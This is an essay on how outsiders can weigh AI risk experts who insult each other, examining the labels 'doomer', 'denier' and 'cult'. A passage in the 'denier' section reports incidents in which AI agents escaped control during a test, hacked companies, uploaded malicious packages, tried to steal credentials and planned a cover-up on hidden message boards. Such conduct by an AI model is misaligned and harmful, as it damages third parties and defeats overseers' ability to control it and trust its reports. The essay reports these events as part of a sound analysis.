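# Ridicule, labels and status attacks in disputes over AI risk

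## How outsiders judge experts who insult each other

Researchers, company executives and commentators disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI systems, who thinks it is effectively zero. The debate is often hostile, and people on either side call their opponents doomers, deniers or cultists and question their training, intelligence and motives. Field says the online debate has begun to turn tribal.

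An AI risk proponent argues that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe or human extinction. An AI risk skeptic argues that this risk is small, incoherent or a distraction, whatever the skeptic thinks of AI's other harms. A novice cannot judge the technical arguments directly and has to decide whom to believe. Nearly everyone is a novice, including most of the legislators and journalists who must take a position, and even some people who work in machine learning lack relevant knowledge. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, and 63 percent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The respondents least worried about catastrophe knew such concepts least well, while the most worried knew slightly less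 about standard machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of ignorance with some justification. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship program.

### The camps

AI risk proponents include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Many others belong to a research community known as AI safety, which grew out of the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Some skeptics want AI to advance faster and see talk of catastrophe as a pretext for rules that would delay large benefits. The most committed of them call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. Other skeptics care most about harms that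 AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Their field is called AI ethics, and many of them make what Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the distraction argument, that a focus on improbable future disasters draws money, talent and attention away from people AI systems are hurting now. The two groups share little beyond their skepticism, since accelerationists generally want less regulation of AI companies and ethicists want more.

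The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is the harder one to explain, because both communities distrust the large AI companies and support many of the same rules. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023; revised in 2024 as *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*) describes how the quarrel hardened. Existing tension became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who worked on AI's social effects attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers and disregarding the damage the industry was already doing.

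Many of the complaints between AI ethicists and AI safety researchers were about manners. Ethicists complained that safety researchers dismissed their concerns as dumb or as a squabble over status, and that some ethicists had lost their jobs for raising problems while companies poured money into AI safety. Safety researchers complained that ethicists used pejoratives instead of arguments, calling the fear of catastrophe a fetish or a pseudo-religion and language models "spicy autocorrect". One person quoted in the 2023 version described a taboo under which "you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person". Different habits of conversation made things worse. Bristow and colleagues had heard of safety researchers who came to ethics conferences and pressed people on why they dismissed the danger of rogue AI. Safety researchers may ordinarily question each other this bluntly, but the ethicists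 felt interrogated. These reports call for some caution because Bristow and colleagues withheld several references to protect individuals, including the source for "dumb". They also stress that the two camps are stereotypes that fit many people badly, and they advise readers short of time to skip the description and go straight to the debunking.

### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) called the outsider's predicament the novice/2-experts problem. A scientist can test a colleague's reliability against what the scientist already knows, but a novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, and needs other evidence. Goldman compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments for their own views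 and against their rivals'; whether other experts agree with one side or the other; appraisals of the two by people qualified to rate them, including degrees and other credentials; signs of interest or bias; and the experts' track records.

A novice can rarely judge experts' arguments on their merits. Goldman separates esoteric statements, which belong to the field of expertise and whose truth the novice cannot determine, from exoteric statements, which lie outside it and which the novice may be able to check. For example, the claim that a given training method leaves a neural network with lasting goals is esoteric, while the claim that a scientist once forecast that no machine would pass a bar exam is exoteric. Some esoteric statements are unintelligible to outsiders, but many in the dispute over AI catastrophe are in plain words. Anyone can understand the sentence "a sufficiently capable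 machine will resist being switched off", so listeners can easily assume they are able to judge it, and a joke about killer robots works best on those who do.

Goldman suggests that the novice look at the pattern of the exchange. Suppose expert E1 offers an apparent rebuttal whenever expert E2 presents evidence, but E2 never manages one when E1 presents evidence. The novice cannot tell whether E1's rebuttals are true but can see the pattern, and a good explanation of it is that E1 knows more about the subject or reasons about it better. Goldman calls E1's advantage in the exchange dialectical superiority. It gives the novice an indirect justification, which is a reason to think that E1 has good reasons, without having those reasons. He says that it is an indicator rather than proof, and that he does not mean skill in debate. Quick, smooth answers may come from long familiarity with the objections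 or merely from coaching.

An insult does not strengthen E2's case. If E1 presents evidence and E2 replies that only a fool would believe it, E2 has not answered the evidence. But an audience can mistake a sharp insult for an answer, so novices have to discount it, as they do other kinds of rhetorical polish.

Counting heads is the next resort, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory why the count can mislead. Let H be the disputed hypothesis, and let X and Y be the facts that two experts believe it. On learning that the first expert believes H, a novice should multiply the odds on H by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false:

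P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)

On learning that both believe it, the novice should multiply the odds by

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)

A second expert's agreement with the first raises the odds that a claim is true only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose the first expert's belief triples the odds. If the second would agree 80 percent of the time whether the claim is true or false, that agreement leaves the odds unchanged. An equally good expert who reached the same view independently would triple them again. Goldman calls an expert whose agreement adds nothing a "non-discriminating reflector", and a guru's disciple is the extreme case.

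Goldman points out that people in the same field commonly rely on the same few authorities, so it is nearly always right to discount their agreement somewhat. There is reason to do this for both sides of the AI dispute. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of co-author links were between people in the same community. Co-authors don't necessarily copy each other's opinions, and the study's keyword method placed half of the repeat authors in a mixed category. Still, a hundred signatures from people who train and publish together carry less weight than a hundred separate judgments, and the same is true when a hundred such people repeat an insult.

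Credentials do little to separate the leading experts in each camp, since LeCun holds the same Turing Award as Hinton and Bengio. Evidence of experts' interests is easier for a novice to find, and it can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies paid for. But such evidence helps a novice choose between two experts only if one is less compromised than the other. An AI company may gain from talk of extinction, which makes its product sound powerful, or from denials of the risk, which would spare it regulation.

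Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Claims that only experts can assess when they are made can sometimes be checked by anyone later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether an eclipse would darken Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it does. A layperson can therefore check whether an expert is repeatedly right about such things. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do can be checked this way because they come due within a few years. But a prediction of human extinction can't be confirmed in time to help anyone choose an adviser, and each year without a catastrophe is compatible with both camps' views. A novice can learn who foresaw the growth of AI's abilities, which is relevant, but must still guess how far that skill extends to predicting the dangers.

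### Answering one's critics

Goldman treats a good record of rebuttal as a sign of knowledge, while Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, treats willingness to answer critics as a requirement of trustworthiness in itself. She asks whether a person who testifies on a scientific matter is in a position to know, honest, and epistemically responsible, meaning answerable to other inquirers and responsive to their criticism. She ranks expertise on eight levels, from layperson to leader of the field. The things she counts against a person's honesty include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data, persistent misrepresentation of opponents, and false accusations of dishonesty. By her standards, someone who calls a rival a paid liar without grounds loses credibility.

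Anderson's most useful test for a quarrel is whether a speaker shows what she calls dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, an evolution denialist asserts that no fossils show a transition from one species to another. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern toothed whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. The denialist then repeats the assertion. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denialist did not answer the paleontologist. However, the test does not detect false answers. If the denialist had wrongly objected that two animals in the series were reptiles, Anderson would not have called the reply dialogically irrational, because it would still have responded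 to the evidence.

Anderson adds that the test applies only where a dialogue has verifiably taken place, and there is often none between AI safety and AI ethics, at least in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, and they checked several hundred of the ratings by hand. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", an active effort to discredit the other side that, in their view, often descends into personal attack. Most of the disengaged papers had no need to address the other field, since a paper on a technical measure of fairness, for example, need not discuss extinction. But a novice looking for dialectical superiority will find few sustained exchanges in the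 research literature, and will instead see the quarrel on social media and in the press, where insults are more common and full replies are rarer.

Anderson developed her criteria for global warming, on which an overwhelming majority of climate scientists agree. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can easily apply them, though other philosophers doubt this. When experts have not yet reached a consensus, as with AI catastrophe, she advises laypeople to suspend judgment. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Novices can still use Anderson's criteria to decide whose testimony to discount, but they have no expert consensus to defer to.

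In *Expanding epistemic public trust*, Avitabile and Demichelis (2024) extend the idea of responsibility from disputes among experts to how experts talk to the public. They propose that, when public interests are at stake, an expert's moves in an argument should not hamper public discussion. They ask experts to say "p, because q" rather than just "p". Laypeople can use q without fully understanding it. If one expert says "p, because q" and another says "not-p, because r", a listener can ask the first about r and the second about q, even if the two never meet. The listener couldn't do this if the experts gave only their conclusions.

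Avitabile and Demichelis take their example from an Italian talk show in April 2021, which they retell in simplified form. The politician Claudio Borghi cited the epidemiologist John Ioannidis as saying that COVID-19 lockdowns had brought little or no benefit. The scientist Andrea Crisanti answered, "The nullity of what you said speaks for itself." Borghi also objected that Crisanti was an expert on mosquitoes, not human viruses. Crisanti replied that his training did apply, because the dynamics of an epidemic do not depend on which pathogen causes it. Avitabile and Demichelis hold that only the reasoned reply gave viewers grounds for trust. They add in their notes that Ioannidis appeared on the same program a week later and corrected what Borghi had attributed to him. Crisanti therefore had good reason to resist the claim, but viewers could not tell from his dismissal whether he was right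 or why.

### Insults, reasons and facts about people

Ridicule presents a claim or a person as laughable, with or without giving a reason. A label is a short name that both describes and judges. "Doomer" is an obvious example, but Bristow and colleagues find judgments in polite terms too. They say that calling bias a "short-term" problem can suggest that the people who work on it are shortsighted, and that reserving "safety" for preventing extinction implies that a wrongful arrest by a biased system is not a safety issue. A status attack lowers someone's standing, for instance by disparaging their credentials, intelligence, motives or way of life, without addressing their claim. A substantive reply gives a reason that bears on whether the claim is true, or answers an objection that someone has already made.

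These often appear together in one sentence. The invented examples below are all replies to the claim that an advanced AI might resist being switched off.

| Move | Invented example | What a novice can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Insult alone | "Anyone who believes that has watched too many films." | Nothing that bears on the claim |
| Insult with a reason | "Anyone who believes that has watched too many films: the program stops when the operator cuts the power." | Drop the first half and keep the second |
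| Reason alone | "The program stops when the operator cuts the power." | See whether the other side has an answer |
| Relevant personal remark | "The man who says so sells insurance against AI failures." | Check it, and adjust trust in his word |

A proponent could make the same four moves against a skeptic by changing a few words. The reason in the table may well be a bad one. Experts disagree about it, and 35 percent of Field's respondents agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The reason is still useful to a novice, because a proponent can reply that a capable system might have copied itself to another machine, and the novice can then see whether the skeptic addresses the reply. No one can reply to the remark about films. When an expert gives both an insult and a reason, a novice who dismisses the reason because the expert was rude errs as badly as one who accepts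 the insult in its place.

Personal remarks need more care, since three of Goldman's five sources of evidence (credentials, interests and track records) are facts about people. A workable test is whether a novice can check the remark and whether, if true, it would make the person less likely to be right or candid. A remark about the insurance salesman's livelihood passes this test, but one about his haircut doesn't. Even a remark that passes affects only how much weight to give his word, and doesn't rebut any argument he offers.

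Remarks that Anderson's criteria permit can be close to insults. She counts it against people if they promote crackpot theories on other subjects or choose to associate with crackpots, and in an angry dispute each side calls the other crackpots. To guard against this, she considers only theories that the general public already knows to be baseless, so the disputed theory itself cannot be used as evidence against the people who hold it. Borghi's remark about mosquitoes is also a borderline case. It was meant to lower Crisanti's standing, but it also raised a fair question about whether his training covered the subject, and he could answer it with a reason.

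## The labels "doomer" and "denier"

Skeptics often call AI risk proponents doomers, and some proponents call skeptics deniers. Both words come from older arguments about disaster and carry assumptions that poorly fit many people in the AI dispute.

### From peak oil to AI

In the 2000s, people on internet forums discussed peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon begin a permanent decline. By 2008 forum members were using "doomer" for those who expected society to collapse as a result. Some called themselves doomers, including Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who advised readers of his website to modify their homes for the collapse and to consider not having children. Others were fairly cheerful. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, told fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude".

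The word became gloomier in 2018, when users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon character called the Doomer, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". He was one of several caricatures with names modeled on "boomer". A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay brought the word to a wider public. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, went further in a paper that many self-described climate doomers admired, claiming that civilization would break down soon whatever anyone did and that people should prepare for it. The climate scientist Michael Mann called this a "dangerous new strain of crypto-denialism", because it would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change.

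People who discussed AI risk already used the word "doom" in "P(doom)", their shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term goes back at least to a 2009 comment on a forum of the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning that took up AI risk early. It became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. "Doomer" was an easy name for anyone with a high P(doom). But unlike Bendell and the man in the beanie, AI risk proponents who do safety research or campaign for new laws think people can still prevent the catastrophe they fear.

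### Who uses "doomer" now

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, has done much to spread the word "doomer" in American politics. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His reason, as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), was that five large American companies were competing closely, so no single AI model was about to dominate the rest. This argument has some force against one route to catastrophe, in which a single system pulls so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. It has little force against others, such as one in which all five companies cut corners on safety as they compete. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change.

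By November 2025 Sacks was speaking of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* his claim that Americans distrust AI because of a $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruists, not because it threatens their jobs or privacy. A non-expert can look into who funds whom, but even if Sacks is right about the money, he has not shown that the people who receive it are wrong about AI.

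Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that in September 2026 Trump called the AI industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and listed them as hoaxes alongside climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks was milder that month, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic".

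In many of these reports the word "doomer" comes from the journalist. Trump's word was "hoax", and Basu wrote of a "war on AI doomers". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and complained of "doomsday narratives". Two weeks later a *Fortune* headline called him the biggest foil to "AI doomerism". *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2026) applied the word to the industry's own leaders, after Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Editors who would hesitate to print "crank" in a headline evidently regard "doomer" as an ordinary name for a position.

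Writers do not agree on which position "doomer" names. In a January article about Sacks, Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That definition would include someone who expects mass unemployment but no catastrophe. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* reserves the term for a "particularly extreme subset" of those concerned about existential risk and gives Yudkowsky as an example. In the same article, Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, calls the word a "group signifier" that identifies its users as effective accelerationists. Now that the word appears in headlines across the press, readers can infer less about a writer who uses it.

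Few of the people described as "doomers" have adopted the label. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studied the AI safety community around San Francisco, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone there call themselves a doomer. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in an article excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, wrote that it was "a weird time to be an AI doomer" but added that many of the people he was describing would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety.

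Some people call themselves doomers. The programmer Borretti (2026) did so in *The Education of a Doomer*, which explains how he went from optimism about AI to extreme concern. He discusses politics before extinction. If AI makes human labor worthless, he argues, people can no longer threaten to withdraw it, and a state with machines to fight its wars has no need to keep them content. He had once assumed that a universal income would provide for everyone, but came to doubt that a government would keep paying people who had no economic or political power. A reader who knew only the label would probably guess wrong about where his argument starts.

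Amodei rejects the label "doomer". "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said in a July 2025 interview that Fortune (2025) reported. In a profile for the newsletter Big Technology, he explained that his father died of an illness that researchers learned to cure a few years later, so he resents the suggestion that he wants to slow AI down because he doesn't see how it could help the sick. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown, so his critics were partly right. But they were wrong if they took this to mean that he saw little good in the technology, and he was still running a company that builds it.

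### A probability, a mood and a policy

"Doomer" can refer to how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, how they feel about it, or what they want governments and companies to do. People who use the word often assume these go together.

Even the probabilities that Geoffrey Hinton, Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris give can't be used to rank the three men, because the numbers are similar but refer to different events over different periods. Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 20 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives more than 10 percent for AI killing all humans within a decade. Shlegeris, a safety researcher, says there is "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI will stop people from going about life normally, which includes death, enslavement and the side effects of a major war.

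People who warn of extinction from AI also differ in mood. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) contrasts Hubinger and Shlegeris, who write about extinction in a calm, even clinical, tone, with the protesters of Stop AI, some of whom have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Wennerberg finds the calm unsettling. He says he would be out of his mind if he believed there was a 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction next year, and he thinks outsiders doubt the researchers' sincerity because they don't act frightened. This explains why the researchers fail to persuade, but calm is weak evidence of insincerity, since surgeons and bomb disposal officers also learn to discuss death calmly.

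People can be gloomy without thinking about AI. The title of Torres's *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) comes from a remark a political scientist made in about 2017 on the state of the world in general. Torres calls the mood of a whole period an "existential mood", which depends on what people assume about whether human extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether it could come soon and whether it is eventually inevitable. Someone who thinks extinction is quite probable but avoidable has more reason for urgency than for despair.

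People's estimates of the risk don't determine which policies they support either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that on the current path an AI system will match the employees of an AI laboratory at research sometime in 2027, and warns that the world would then be in a very bad position. Yet Wennerberg describes the group's plan as building superintelligence more slowly and handing over control around 2040. The group regards a permanent halt as unrealistic. The conservative writer Gregory Conti, who is not an AI forecaster, wants the laboratories to close. Wennerberg says this makes Conti more committed to safety than the safety researchers.

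The label can cover people with very different views, as three invented examples show. Ana thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next ten years, and she works for a company that builds AI. Ben puts the chance at 95 percent and wants governments to ban advanced AI. Chloe puts it at 2 percent and wants an international treaty to limit advanced AI.

| Possible meaning of "doomer" | Ana (10%, builds AI) | Ben (95%, wants a ban) | Chloe (2%, wants a treaty) |
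|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks catastrophe more likely than not | No | Yes | No |
| Has given up hope | No | No | No |
| Wants governments to restrict AI | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks unconstrained AI would do more harm than good | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |

Ben fits most meanings of "doomer", but not the one that came from the cartoon, which describes someone who has given up, because he is campaigning for a ban. Ana's estimate of the risk is five times Chloe's, yet she may want fewer restrictions. She may think that other companies would build the same systems less carefully, or that the diseases AI could cure justify the risk. Chloe's position is also coherent. A 2% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 160 million lives, and someone who thinks a treaty could prevent most of that loss may support it while believing that things will almost certainly turn out fine.

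If ten years passed without a catastrophe and a commentator announced that the doomers were wrong, the announcement would be fair to Ben but not to Ana or Chloe. Ben had given such a decade a probability of 5 percent, Ana 90 percent and Chloe 98 percent. The likelihood ratio between Chloe's view and Ben's is 98/5, so the quiet decade is nearly twenty times as probable on her view as on his, which is strong evidence against his. The ratio between Chloe's view and Ana's is 98/90, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence against Ana's.

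### The search for another name

People who worry about AI have argued among themselves over whether to tolerate the word "doomer". Critics of the word say it turns a belief into an identity. Someone may think, given the evidence so far, that AI will probably end badly, and may change their mind next year. Once others call that person a doomer, the opinion begins to look like a lasting trait, and giving it up feels like leaving a group. Those who disagree also become a named group. People reason poorly about anything that has become part of who they are, as arguments over religion and party politics show, so these critics argue that the label makes both sides think less clearly.

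Opponents of the word "doomer" also complain that outsiders chose it, mostly to mock, and that it sounds like "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss the opinions of their elders. They also find it vague. One critic had taken it to mean someone with a P(doom) above 80 percent, then asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions. The critic suggested saying what one means, for example "people who assign 80 percent or more to doom". Such phrases are clumsy, but the critic thought this might be an advantage, because it would discourage people from talking about each other instead of arguments. For those who insisted on something short, the critic suggested "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned".

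A commenter replied that no accurate and neutral name existed. The group used to call itself the AI safety community, until Yudkowsky decided that others had taken over the phrase for more respectable and less urgent work. He proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone adopted. But people will find some name for a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program. The commenter considered "AI safety" inaccurate and "doomer" rude, and chose to use "doomer" until the movement settled on something better.

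The commenter was right that critics need some way to refer to the people they criticize, and the obvious substitutes have faults. "AI pessimist" would cover Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI who are pessimistic about its effects but scathing about talk of doom. Many proponents prefer "AI safety advocate", but AI ethicists object when others use "safety" to mean only the prevention of extinction. Some people also want a word for a whole cluster of beliefs, not just for belief in a high probability of doom. Others said that staff at some AI safety organizations in Berkeley used "doomer" without malice, and a group can sometimes adopt an insult and use it until it is no longer insulting.

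In presenting a choice between rudeness and inaccuracy, the commenter assumes that "doomer" is accurate, but the cases of Ana, Ben and Chloe show that it isn't. Critics can instead name what they object to, such as Ben's forecast or Chloe's treaty. This takes a few more words but tells a novice what the dispute is about. It is less certain how much it would calm the quarrel, because, as another participant pointed out, people on social media would probably keep forming tribes whatever they called each other.

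### Who counts as a denier

"Denier" has a shorter history in the AI debate. In the same argument over "doomer", one participant imagined skeptics retorting that proponents had started it by calling them "AI risk deniers". Another asked whether anyone had actually called them that, and the first could recall only a single meme, which they couldn't find again. By September 2026 the phrase had appeared in a national magazine headline, *The Nation*'s *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026).

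Futrelle supports his warning with incidents from the summer. In late July OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a technology company. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a store of code that much of the software industry relies on. The researchers who uncovered this activity said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". In August outside investigators whom OpenAI had brought in published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. They found that some 1,200 agents had taken part and had planned both the hack and a cover-up on secret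 message boards they had built.

To show what insiders believe, Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was judging how closely the attack resembled a takeover, not estimating the probability that one will happen. Futrelle also cites Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's warning that people in the industry sincerely fear extinction by the end of the decade.

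The incidents are strong evidence against the claim that AI agents cannot escape a test, work together in large numbers or hide what they have done. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because attacking websites is far less destructive than killing everyone. *MIT Technology Review* attributed the hacking to a defective model whose training had gone wrong, while others had seen a model that was too clever. A proponent can answer that the danger is training that goes wrong without its makers noticing, and that a more capable model with the same defect would do more damage. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about what they imply for more powerful systems, and a person can be badly mistaken about those implications without denying anything that happened.

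Prominent skeptics have little in common beyond their doubts about extinction. Huang's zero is an extreme claim. A person who meant it literally could never change their mind, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. But most people who say "zero" probably mean "too small to worry about", and Huang seems to take the summer's incidents seriously. Hong (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents.

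In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, called the public debate a "clown show" and the end-of-humanity scenarios "complete and absolute nonsense". He also said that AI agents pose real risks, and named cybersecurity and product liability among his concerns. But he poorly described the view he was mocking, as a fear that machines will "come alive and realise they're being exploited". Proponents who argue from instrumental convergence don't assume this. They expect a system to resist being switched off simply when that would interfere with its task. Kaplan should give them a better answer, but failing to do so does not make him a denier.

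The label "denier" fits left-wing critics of the industry worst. On the day Futrelle's article appeared, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story the AI industry has imposed on the public. Lennard clearly thinks AI is dangerous, so calling her an AI risk denier assumes that extinction is the only risk that counts.

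Trump comes closest to fitting the label "denier". He calls the danger a hoax, which implies that the people who warn of it are making it up, but there is a good deal of evidence that they are sincere. Wennerberg, who declines to judge whether the predictions are true, accepts that the researchers believe them. Sincere people can still be wrong, so someone could reject Trump's conspiracy theory and agree with him that the robots will not take over.

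### The comparison with climate denial

People who hear "denier" in an argument about a global threat will probably think of climate change, where the word makes sense because there is measured warming and an expert consensus to deny. Nobody has measured an AI takeover, and Hinton and Kaplan, who have both spent decades in the field, disagree completely about whether one could happen. The label "AI risk denier" may therefore lead a novice to assume a consensus that does not exist, which is a more serious fault than rudeness.

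Commercial interests also line up differently than in the climate dispute. Oil companies had an obvious reason to play down global warming. In the AI dispute, the heads of several leading laboratories are among those warning of the risk, while the head of Nvidia, which sells them chips, dismisses it. A novice therefore can't assume that industry money is on the side of doubt.

The comparison is better when a skeptic says that governments can ignore AI because experts disagree about it. Some people who doubted climate change made the same mistake of treating uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. If well-informed people put the chance of extinction anywhere near 10 percent, their disagreement with other experts does not make it safe to go ahead. But a critic can say that the skeptic's conclusion doesn't follow without using the word "denier".

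A narrower use of "denier" could be fair, as a name for people who show what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. Someone who kept saying that no AI agent has ever broken out of a test, without ever mentioning the reports of 2026, would be denying a documented fact. The word would then describe how someone treats a particular piece of evidence, and it would apply equally to a proponent who ignored a refutation.

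### Research on labels in the climate dispute

Researchers have studied such labels in the climate dispute for longer. Howarth and Sharman (2015), in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, reviewed the academic literature on labels such as "skeptic" and "alarmist" and concluded that they both reflect and contribute to the debate's hostility. In a summary for The Conversation, they noted that politicians had railed against "flat-earth climate sceptics", popular science writers had called their critics "climate change alarmists", and some people had proposed calling anyone who said "denier" a "global warming Nazi". The last label was presumably a retort to the word's echo of Holocaust denial.

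Howarth and Sharman argued that the labels academics construct, like those people use in policy debates, exclude and dismiss people of every opinion, and that sorting people into types draws attention away from why they hold their views. Howarth told Energy Live News (2015) that there are no labels for people in the middle of the range or for those who take no part in the debate, which makes opinion look more divided than it is. The AI dispute also has no popular label for someone like Chloe, with her 2 percent and her treaty, so a reader who had heard only of doomers and deniers would not know that anyone held her position. In *Why we need to lose labels in the climate debate* (2015), Howarth and Sharman recommended dropping the antagonistic labels, hoping that people would then discuss specific points of disagreement.

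Their case is plausible, but it comes from a review of other people's work, not an experiment in which some participants read "denier" and others read a milder term, so it can't show how much of the hostility the labels cause and how much they merely express. The nearest research on wording concerns names for the problem itself. *“Global Warming” versus “Climate Change” and the Influence of Labeling on Public Perceptions* reviews studies of whether the choice between those two terms affects how serious people think the problem is, how they feel about it and how certain they are that it exists. Because a name for a topic doesn't insult anyone, such studies provide little evidence about how people respond to a name for themselves or their opponents.

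Researchers could test the effect of these labels directly and fairly simply. They could give every participant the same argument that advanced AI might resist control, tell half of them that it came from an "AI doomer" and the other half that it came from "a researcher who is worried about AI", and compare how far each group changed its mind. They could do the same with an argument from an "AI risk denier". To test the complaint about identity, they would also need to label some of the participants and see whether they became slower to revise their opinions when the evidence changed.

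## The charge that AI safety is a cult

People aim "doomer" and "denier" at individuals. Critics who call AI safety a cult go further by suggesting that so many people share an alarming opinion because they picked it up from each other. If that is right, a novice can ignore all these people without hearing their arguments.

The best-known version of the charge comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Andreessen (2023) dismissed murderous robots as something out of the movies. He wrote that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult", which was "obvious to everyone in the Bay Area but probably not outside of it". He compared the cult to millenarian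 sects that have repeatedly expected the end of the world.

Andreessen also gave reasons. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, complains that he psychoanalyzed the people who voice concerns and made only one point about the issue itself, that AI has no goals "because it's not alive". This is slightly unfair, since he also wrote that people own and control AI "like any other technology". People who worry about AI risk can answer both points. A chess program isn't alive but still plays to win, and the AI agents that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026 escaped their owners' control for a time. Another reply, *Why AI may not save the world*, names Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Elon Musk among those who think AI could develop goals of its own. Their agreement answers the cult charge only if they didn't simply take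 the idea from one another.

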